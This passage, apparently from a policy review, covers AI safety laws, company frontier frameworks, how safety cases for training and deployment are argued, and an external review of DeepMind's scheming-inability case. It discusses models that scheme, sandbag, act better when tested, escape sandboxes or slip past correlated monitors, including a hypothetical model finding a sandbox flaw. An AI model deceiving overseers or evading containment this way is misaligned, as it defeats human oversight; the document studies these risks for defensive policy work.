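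The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined the justification. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. For any other cause, such as a new way to get round the safeguards, it has a reasonable time to update the report while the model stays in use. Otherwise, the company must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions.

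Duties are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on quick tests of dangerous abilities and raise no materially different risks. The company then doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators. This tier should save a lot of work on minor versions, but if the quick tests miss a new ability, the company can skip the outside evaluation that might have caught it.

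The AI Office doesn't approve model reports. The Commission can investigate afterwards, fine the company, and require it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. This resembles the Seveso rules for chemical plants, except that a new British plant has to wait for the authority's conclusions.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its fullest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. By the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played.

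The law also covers models used only inside the company. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. Even a company's longest experiments could therefore start and finish between summaries, and the office has no power to delay a model while it reads one.

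Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty makes published promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, a developer could say that it "may consider" pausing after a certain test result, which it can't violate, instead of committing to pause within 24 hours.

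New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, with a published framework and a report at release. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The law also creates a state office to oversee developers, but they don't need its approval before releasing a model.

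Illinois adds independent audits, which could address the kind of weakness GAO found at DOE, whose oversight office did not check the entries in its own database. But auditing a company against its own framework only shows whether it kept its commitments, and a vague framework is easy to meet. An auditor who reports afterwards also can't refuse permission.

### How one company fits these laws together

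OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules with one set of documents. It is the framework California requires the company to publish, and it also serves as the public summary of the framework the EU requires. OpenAI's model report for the EU also serves as its transparency report for California. In its May 2026 announcement, OpenAI said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

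The laws cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's own policy does. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other company policies.

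Its capability tiers are mostly the earlier ones renamed. In cybersecurity and biology, Tier 2 closely follows the definition of High, and Tier 3 that of Critical. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what people can already find. OpenAI also sets three tiers for loss of control, which it describes as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. A model in the third of these is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. A developer would probably struggle to show by testing that a model has stayed below that tier, because a model above it might well behave normally during the tests.

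For each model, OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. Listing these conditions is useful in any safety case, because later readers can see when to reassess the risk. OpenAI may ask outside experts for advice but doesn't commit to doing so.

The framework also contains the six-monthly check from the European code. OpenAI will decide twice a year whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but will not consider an update necessary if:

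- the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- the company plans to release a more capable model within a month; or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

At the present pace of releases, this check may rarely matter. If a developer releases a more capable model every four months, each model is surpassed before the six months are up. The check is mainly useful when releases slow down, or when a company keeps improving the surrounding software without changing the model. The second exception could leave the old report out of date if the more capable model is delayed, so the company ought to reconsider the update once the month has passed.

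OpenAI will review the whole framework at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days after making them. Outsiders can therefore object to a weaker rule only once it is in force.

### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored such frameworks from 12 companies in a study at the non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passage from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

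Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion. The ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other but would still fall well short of the benchmark.

The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75 per cent and the median 20. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and most had no senior executive responsible for risk. Both are fairly ordinary arrangements that a company could copy from a bank. In risk analysis the ceiling was only 39 per cent, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knew how to do it well, or at least that nobody had committed to it. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.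 Without that definition, a reviewer can't really judge whether a safety case shows that a model is safe enough.

Many frameworks left important decisions open with phrases such as "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who made the final decision. Some commitments became weaker between versions without clear justification.

The percentages need careful interpretation. The researchers took their benchmark from a framework that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had proposed with others earlier that year. Another group could reasonably weight the criteria differently. Scoring took judgement, and the study looked at whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was or whether the company kept it. A careless company with a long policy could therefore outscore a careful one with a short policy. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. The finding about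 vague language is more robust than any company's total because readers can check it against the published passages.

### Proposals from late 2026

According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft bill for Congress would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Companies would also have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely.

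Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill reverses the burden of proof in a safety case. An oil company has to show the regulator that its platform is safe, but under the bill officials would have to show that a model was imminently dangerous, probably using evidence that the developer holds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said in October that it would revise the bill.

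The following month, the company's chief executive made a broader proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general pacing of the frontier. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, a company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. No current American or European law sets that deadline. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the mandatory testing. Authorities could also block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

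Amodei's speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Because the wait is fixed, a backlog of safety cases doesn't lengthen it, and companies can plan for it. But the wait also ends on time if nobody has read the safety case, so it works as a hold point only if someone can extend it.

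Critics say the outline does too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, safety experts argue that it would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed limit. InfoCom reports that the test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models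 improve.

The proposal rightly requires the safety case argument before the model becomes more dangerous. It also needs someone who can tell when a model is approaching the limit. OpenAI published the trend in its models' scores on perplexity, its preferred measure, but it calculated the scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

The proposal leaves enforcement open, and a new industry body could do some of it. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards organisation by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Shared standards could keep a careful company from falling behind less careful competitors. But the companies would be writing the rules they have to follow, and a standards body can't refuse permission unless its members or a government give it that power.

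### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Document | Deadline | Reviewer | May work start before review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Model crosses a High threshold | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Before deployment | Safety Advisory Group; leadership decides | Training yes, deployment no |
| OpenAI, Critical | Model crosses a Critical threshold | The same, with safeguards for development | During development | The same | Development halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
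| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a critical capability level | Safety case | Before general release, and before large-scale internal use for some AI research abilities | Internal governance body | Training and small internal trials yes, those deployments no |
| Anthropic, from version 3 | Calendar | Risk report | Every three to six months | The company; outsiders in certain circumstances | Yes |
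| EU Code of Practice | Model with systemic risk enters the market | Model report | At release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office receives it; the Commission can restrict the model | Yes |
| California, release | New or substantially modified frontier model | Transparency report | At or before release | Nobody has to approve it | Yes |
| California, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services receives it | Yes |
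| New York, from January 2027 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Report similar to California's | At or before release | State office oversees developers but does not approve releases | Yes |
| Illinois | Developer falls under the law | Independent audit | Periodic | Outside auditor | Yes |
| Amodei's outline (proposed) | Training or internal use of a new frontier model | Risk assessment | Before either begins | Government or licensed testers; authorities could block the model | Not settled |
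| OpenAI's proposal (proposed) | Model about to cross an agreed capability limit | Demonstration of adequate safeguards | Before crossing | Not settled | Not past the limit |

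## Argument theory: how a case for a deployment or a training run is built

Most rules for AI companies require a developer to justify a decision but don't specify the form of the justification. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to build such a justification, mostly for releasing a model. A case for a training run has the same parts, but its author has to write about a model that doesn't exist yet.

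### From the top claim to the evidence

Buhl and colleagues treat scope, meaning the conditions under which a safety case holds, as a separate component alongside the claim, the argument and the evidence. Suppose a company wants to sell a coding model to the public and is worried about cyberattacks.

A safety case starts with a top claim, which has to describe an outcome. For example, a company might claim that selling a model for six months will add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage. Claiming that it tested the model with the best available methods, or that the design follows an industry standard, would not be enough, because either could be true and the model could still cause a disaster.

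That number is hard to choose. Safety engineers usually judge a risk by its probability and severity, and Feakins and colleagues point out that if the harm is human extinction, even a negligible probability seems to produce an infinite risk. They suggest the British ALARP standard, which weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit. This may not help, because no cost is too high for a precaution that prevents an infinite harm. A fixed limit on the probability avoids the problem, but someone still has to justify the limit.

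The next step is to define the scope of the safety case. The company will sell access through its website, keep the model's weights secret, and have a second AI system flag suspicious use to staff. If a thief copies the weights, customers can run the model without those precautions, and the safety case no longer applies.

The company then lists its threat models, which are specific accounts of how the harm could happen. For example, a novice might use the model to attack a well-defended business, or a group of experts might use it to work faster. The model might also break into another company's computers by itself while trying to finish a customer's task. Each threat gets its own sub-claim, which needs evidence.

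| Part of the case | What the company writes | An objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Six months of sales add at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a $1 billion attack | Nobody has explained why that risk is acceptable |
| Scope | Website access only, with secret weights and monitoring | A thief could copy the weights from a poorly protected server |
| Threat models | Novices, experts and the model itself | A reviewer names a plausible route to the harm that isn't on the list |
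| Sub-claim about novices | The model can't get a novice through a necessary step of the attack | It succeeds once a tester gives it better tools |
| Sub-claim about experts | It saves an expert too little time to matter | The experts in the trial had an hour to learn how to use it |
| Sub-claim about the model itself | It rarely attempts a break-in, and monitoring would stop one | It behaves better when it recognises a test |
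| Evidence | Test results, a trial with experts, reports by outside attackers | The model saw the test questions during training |

The author also has to explain why the sub-claims add up to the top claim. The company might allow 3 in 100,000 for each of the three threats and keep 1 in 100,000 for threats nobody has thought of, for a total of 1 in 10,000. Adding the probabilities gives an upper limit on the total risk whether or not the threats are independent. The figures are mostly guesses, but a reviewer can see from them where the author thinks the risk lies and how little the company has set aside for surprises.

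### The inability argument and why it expires

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four types. The simplest is inability, the argument that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if it tried or a user tried to make it. This argument doesn't require knowing how the model is inclined to behave, which is hard to measure.

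The coding company builds this argument about novices by starting with the harm and working back to the steps needed to cause it. A novice who wants to cripple a well-defended business has to find a way in, take over more machines and avoid detection for long enough to do damage. If the novice can't manage one of these steps alone, and neither the model nor anyone else can supply the help, the attack fails. So testers build a practice network and ask the model to complete each step. They give it good tools, many attempts and extra training that removes its refusals, since a determined user might get round the refusals.

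Failing every attempt doesn't prove that the model can't do the task. If it fails n independent attempts, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below this limit:

Highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 60 failures in a row, the model might still succeed up to 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). To get the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Testing an easier version of the task often takes less work, because a model that fails the easier version is unlikely to succeed at the harder one. The tests will still mislead if the model deliberately does badly, or if the public is better at using it than the testers were.

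An inability argument also stops holding as models improve. Suppose the company sets its red line at attacks that take a human expert 40 hours, and its present model can do tasks that take five. If it releases a new model every four months and each can do tasks twice as long as the last one could, the next three models will reach 10, 20 and 40 hours, and the company will no longer be able to use the argument after a year.

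The company's argument fails sooner if it includes a buffer for improvements after release, as Buhl and colleagues do in their sketch. Suppose better software will double the length of task a model can handle, and further training will add another 25%. The company should then treat the five-hour model as a 12.5-hour model and the ten-hour model as a 25-hour one. The 20-hour model counts as a 50-hour one, which exceeds the 40-hour limit, so the argument fails after eight months, even though that model can handle only half the limit when it is released.

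### Arguments for more capable models

The other types are control, trustworthiness and deference. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but argues that the safeguards around it would prevent it. The usual safeguards are containment, which limits what the model can reach, and monitoring, which detects bad behaviour in time for someone to stop it.

Developers often use several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses, but the layers may fail together. Suppose a sandbox stops all but 1 in 1,000 escape attempts, and a monitor misses 1 in 100 of those that get through. If the failures are unrelated, 1 attempt in 100,000 succeeds. But if the only attempts that get out of the sandbox come from a model that also knows how to hide from the monitor, close to 1 in 1,000 succeed. A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer tested the layers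 together.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that the model won't do harm, even though it could and nothing would reliably stop it. The evidence might include the model's behaviour in difficult tests and an analysis of what training rewarded. This is hard to establish because a model with bad intentions has a reason to behave well during tests. Even showing that the model is trustworthy might not be enough. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that people could lose control of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding.

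Deference applies when people can no longer judge the evidence themselves and rely on AI advisers they have reason to trust. Someone first has to make a convincing case that those advisers are honest and competent.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to depend more on the later types as models become more capable. A single safety case can combine several types. The coding company might use an inability argument for the risk that the model helps novices, and a control argument for the risk that the model itself breaks in. If the next model can help a novice, the company has to replace the inability argument but may be able to keep most of the rest.

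### Keeping a case up to date

Replacing one part of a case is quicker if the author has recorded what depends on it. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2015 to make such updates routine. The operator identifies the parts of the argument it is least sure of and collects data on them while the system runs. It then checks whether the argument still holds and, if necessary, changes the system or the safety case. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI, with software that does part of the updating.

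For example, the coding company claims that its monitor catches at least 99 per cent of attempted break-ins. Every week staff plant 1,000 new attempts in the model's activity. One week the monitor catches only 970. The software marks the claim and every other claim that relies on it as unsupported, and the company has to repair the monitor or restrict the model. Reviewers reread only the affected part, which saves time if new versions arrive every few weeks.

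A dynamic case can also create more work. If the company tracks 50 such indicators and each gives a false alarm in one week out of 100, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given week is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Reviewers who see a false alarm most fortnights may start to dismiss alarms. The indicators also cover only the threats on the company's list, so a person still has to look for new threats.

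### A case for the whole life of a system

Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment in the way that Feakins and colleagues criticise, applying each case to a particular "deployment window". They mention that a developer could adapt the method to decide whether to continue training, but Feakins and colleagues think this separates decisions that belong together.

They have the same complaint about Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who describe separate components such as a "pretraining safety case". Filtering weapons research out of the pretraining data, for instance, changes how much later safety training has to achieve. If separate teams write the two cases, each may assume the other has dealt with the problem, as the three organisations responsible for the Nimrod did.

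Their worked argument starts with the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal by hazardous event, meaning something that can cause harm, and use two examples, though a real case would include many more. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The second is the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

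They then divide the control of each event into development, deployment and the period after deployment, which makes six goals, each with its own evidence. For instance, the case has to show what the developer did about weapons knowledge while building the model, how it limits the danger at release, and how it would notice a problem later. They draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram in which every claim leads down to the evidence for it. The diagram can also show how confident the author is in a claim and which parts are unfinished, so gaps are hard to overlook.

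A shorter example follows the weapons risk through successive safeguards. A developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge, because the pretraining data are too large to clean completely. It therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers to make it refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so it adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that training on human ratings can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

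Under this structure, a developer has to say what it did about a hazard before testing began, but dividing a hazard by stage doesn't show that the safeguards at all three stages are enough. Deceptive alignment is the harder example, because a deceptive model might pass the tests before release and behave well for months afterwards. The case then depends heavily on the goal for development, and nobody yet knows how to train a model that is reliably free of deception. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reduced the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. That is a big improvement, but a long way from the 1 in 10,000 in the coding company's top claim.

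### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of late September 2026 deal with the stage that Feakins and colleagues consider neglected. *Safety Systems*, OpenAI's index of its safety research, describes them as "initial guidelines" on technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. They cover only RL, and The Indian Express notes that they exclude both internal and external deployment.

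The technical part has three pillars: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under alignment training, OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Staff and AI agents look for training tasks that a model could cheat on, and automated graders penalise attempts to cheat. The graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its real reasons. Developers should also track how often the model realises it is being tested, and set a rate at which they block the run.

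Containment covers the sandbox and the research computers around it, and monitoring has to work while the model is acting. 卜 reports that, under the guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This is a useful default because the company then loses only some computing time if staff miss an alert overnight.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, alignment training supports a trustworthiness argument, while containment and monitoring support a control argument. OpenAI doesn't rely on an inability argument, which makes sense because a frontier training run is meant to make the model more capable, so the argument would get weaker every day.

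The operational part includes the written dissent and the vetoes for senior leaders. OpenAI would also make those leaders answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the company should be able to trace everywhere it used that model, for example to produce training data or grade another model, and undo the effects.

Clymer and colleagues had suggested something close to the written dissent. They wanted reviewers to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the Ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's version, in which risk cases would replace safety cases and come from the people responsible for the aircraft. Its decision is therefore weak evidence about the value of paying someone to argue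 that a system is dangerous.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and thezvi doubts that following every guideline would amount to a full safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on lists, since the danger may come from something nobody listed. He would also record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked escape attempt shows that the sandbox held but also casts doubt on the argument that the model is trustworthy.

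In November, OpenAI turned to the later stages and the safety reviews that come before them. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reports that once a model is deployed internally, employees can let it use more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. The containment argument from training no longer applies, because the company deliberately allows this access.

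*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, an OpenAI system that checks whether a research job still has permission each time the job requests output from a model. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, the model can no longer produce output for it, and if Control Room breaks down, all requests fail. The system makes it harder to start work without a safety case. But a job can stay linked to an approved case after the model has advanced beyond the conditions in that case, so somebody also has to check those conditions.

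### An invented training run with three hold points

Suppose a company plans a six-week RL run to make a new model, Osprey, better at long programming jobs. Osprey will write and run code in a sandbox with no internet access. The company has already trained an older model, Heron, in a similar way. The safety case for the Osprey run has three hold points, like the staged reports for a British reactor.

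| | Before the start | Mid-run checkpoint, planned for day 21 | Before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Training won't harm anyone outside the sandbox while Osprey scores below 35 on a hacking test | Training can safely continue until Osprey scores 55 | Twenty engineers can use Osprey on copies of company code for two weeks |
| **Evidence that can exist** | Heron's training records, a small trial run, Heron's attacks on the sandbox, tests of the monitor | Osprey's scores and logs so far, and its own attacks on a copy of the sandbox | Tests of the finished model and the complete training log |
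| **Who decides** | Heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto | The same three | The same three and the head of security |
| **What voids the approval** | A score of 35, new tools or network access, or a broken monitor | A score of 55, a change to the rewards, or an escape attempt | More users or permissions, further training, or an attempt to get round a restriction |

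Before the training run starts, the company can test only the pretrained model, which scores 25 out of 100 on the hacking test. That score is little guide to how Osprey will act after six weeks of reinforcement learning (RL), so the case has to rest on earlier models and on safeguards. A small trial run can show whether the training tasks encourage cheating. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when Help Net Security quoted it as saying that it was holding back its largest planned RL run while it gathered more evidence from smaller-scale training and tests.

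The company also lets Heron attack the sandbox for two weeks, and Heron fails to get out. Heron scores 40 on the hacking test, so this is fair evidence that the sandbox can hold a model of about that ability. It is weak evidence about a better hacker. The approval therefore has to end before Osprey reaches 40, and the company must allow for delays in testing:

Stop level = attacker's score − (fastest likely gain per day × days between one tested version and the next result)

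The company tests Osprey every four days and needs another day to score the test, so a gain can go undetected for up to five days. It expects a gain of at most one point a day, so the stop level is 40 − 1 × 5 = 35, which is the approved limit for the first part of the run.

On day 16 Osprey scores 36. The result arrives on day 17, so the approval lapses four days before the planned hold point and training stops. The company can now get evidence from Osprey itself, which it couldn't do at the start. OpenAI's guidelines recommend doing a safety analysis and then using versions of the model from partway through a run to attack the sandbox. The company does this on a separate copy, and Osprey finds a flaw that Heron missed in the service that supplies software packages.

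After repairing the sandbox, the company needs to test it against an attacker that is better than Osprey will be when the approval next ends. It gives Osprey unlimited time and help from human hackers. Together they score 60 on the hacking test but can't get out of the repaired sandbox. The new stop level is 60 − 5 = 55. This is still an extrapolation, because a more capable model might think of a kind of attack that neither the hackers nor the current Osprey would try. The decision-makers could reasonably choose a lower level.

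The claim changes again before internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Before its engineers start using Osprey, the company can look for evidence on every claim except the third, because there has been no internal use yet. The fourth claim also supports the others, since a clean log is weak evidence if the monitor couldn't have recognised a problem.

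This is why the third approval covers only 20 engineers. OpenAI learned the value of a limited trial in July, when a model failed unexpectedly during internal use. It suspended access, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. If Osprey completes 500 tasks in two weeks without a serious violation, its violation rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000 under the 3 ÷ n rule. At 10,000 tasks a week across a company, that could mean 60 serious violations a week. A trial with no serious violations would therefore support giving more engineers access, but would be weak evidence for giving everyone access at once.

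The head of security joins the decision because they will have to deal with any damage to company systems. All four still work for the company, and their reviews can delay a run. If each of three reviews takes three days, a six-week run loses nine days, about a fifth of its planned length. Reviewers can shorten the wait by reading the evidence as it comes in.

The company should also keep one document for all three decisions. The team preparing for internal use needs to know about the flaw in the package service, because the engineers' own computers may use the same service. If training had a separate safety case, knowledge of the flaw could easily stay with the training team.

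### Is there enough time?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that if very powerful AI arrives soon, AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which must show that the risk of catastrophe is very low. A rigorous safety argument for AI that powerful would depend on unfinished research, and a company that waited for it would fall behind its competitors.

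To reduce delays from writing and review, a company can begin the safety case before the training run and reuse material that still applies. If a thorough case takes 20 weeks and a new model arrives every 12, the first case will be late. But if 14 of those weeks went into the sandbox, monitors and other things the next model shares, the second case needs only six more weeks and can be ready in time. The author must check that the old material still applies. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying also seemed to be reusable evidence of safety, and that turned out to be wrong.

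Reuse doesn't solve the problem of missing research. If nobody knows how to show that a model isn't deceptive, a company can't fix this by starting the safety case earlier. It can restrict the model until a control argument is enough, accept a higher risk and say so, or stop. A safety case at least makes that choice visible. But a company in a hurry could write a weak argument and call it a safety case, which might leave readers worse off than if the company had admitted that it didn't know.

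Greenblatt has a different document in mind. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good reply to the charge that safety cases neglect evidence, but it doesn't remove the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about. A developer can write in a risk report that there is a 2 per cent chance of disaster without having to defend it. Somebody then has to decide whether 2 per cent is acceptable, and the company still needs an argument for that decision.

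### Does the method suit AI?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that safety cases don't suit a technology that changes as fast as AI does. Engineers usually write them for machines whose parts they understand, such as a valve that will fail next year in much the same way as it does now. But AI developers can't predict all the abilities that the next training run will produce. OpenAI says that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

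Buhl and colleagues consider the flexibility of safety cases an advantage. When a test becomes obsolete, a developer can use a better one in its next safety case, whereas a regulator who prescribed the test has to rewrite the rule. Feakins and colleagues expect some engineering techniques to carry over to AI, but they say many quantitative ones may not work well on systems this unpredictable. A flexible format doesn't fill gaps in what researchers know, however. Feakins and colleagues found that none of the AI safety case research they cite had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so quickly.

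The objection is strongest against arguments about how a model will behave, because each new model may behave differently from the one the evidence came from. It is weaker against arguments about containment. In November, OpenAI said that the responsible approach at present is to train frontier models without live internet access. A network engineer can check for an outside connection without understanding the model, and can use much the same checks next year. It is less certain whether the model can find a connection the engineer missed, and the company has to test that again with every new model.

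## Published AI safety cases and what outside reviewers found

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published some of the most detailed arguments that a particular frontier model is safe enough, and outside reviewers have examined several of them. METR agreed each time that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but twice it relied partly on evidence that wasn't in the company's report.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini couldn't scheme

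In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They made an inability argument, claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers don't share. The threat they considered is a model used inside the company that sabotages the company's code, research or decisions.

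According to the argument, a scheming model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running. The bar for stealth is that high because ordinary oversight has been enough to stop nearly all employees from sabotaging the company. The team built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, some of which check whether a model notices a restriction on itself and lifts it. None of the frontier models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability. DeepMind released the tests so that others could run them.

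If a model needs both abilities, showing that it lacks either one is enough. The argument can therefore succeed in two ways, but these aren't independent, because a model that deliberately did badly would probably do so on both sets of tests.

### The review of April 2026

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

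The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a claim stands only if no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer read the case alone before the group compared notes. They then checked the scope and logic, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and assessed the test results. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", each arguing that DeepMind's case did not justify deployment. Throughout the review, they tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, as Leveson recommends.

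Many of the problems were in the wording of the claim. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. It was also unclear whether the "model" included the tools and long-term memory that staff might connect to it. The top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the evidence was only about scheming, and the abstract had the weaker wording "almost certainly incapable".

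The reviewers also questioned whether a model needs exceptional stealth to do severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of unintended orders within 45 minutes. Both were accidents that nobody was trying to hide, so they don't show how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need, and Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. But they show that one harmful change can get past ordinary checks, which weakens DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind supported that premise with only a short paragraph comparing AI to employees, but an AI system can work much faster than an employee, and thousands of copies may share the same flaw.

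The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested. More fundamentally, the reviewers argued that testing behaviour can't by itself justify such a high-stakes decision. Aviation and nuclear regulators also want to know how the organisation designed and built the product.

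None of this is evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit about its reasoning and considered its gaps typical of the field.

Barrett and colleagues could not determine whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or had written it as a research exercise. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is a harsh standard for a research paper. The case lacks a full list of hazards and a named group of users. A research paper doesn't need these, but the omissions are serious if the case informed the release. DeepMind could have made clear which standard to apply by stating the case's purpose.

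### Anthropic's sketches of 2024

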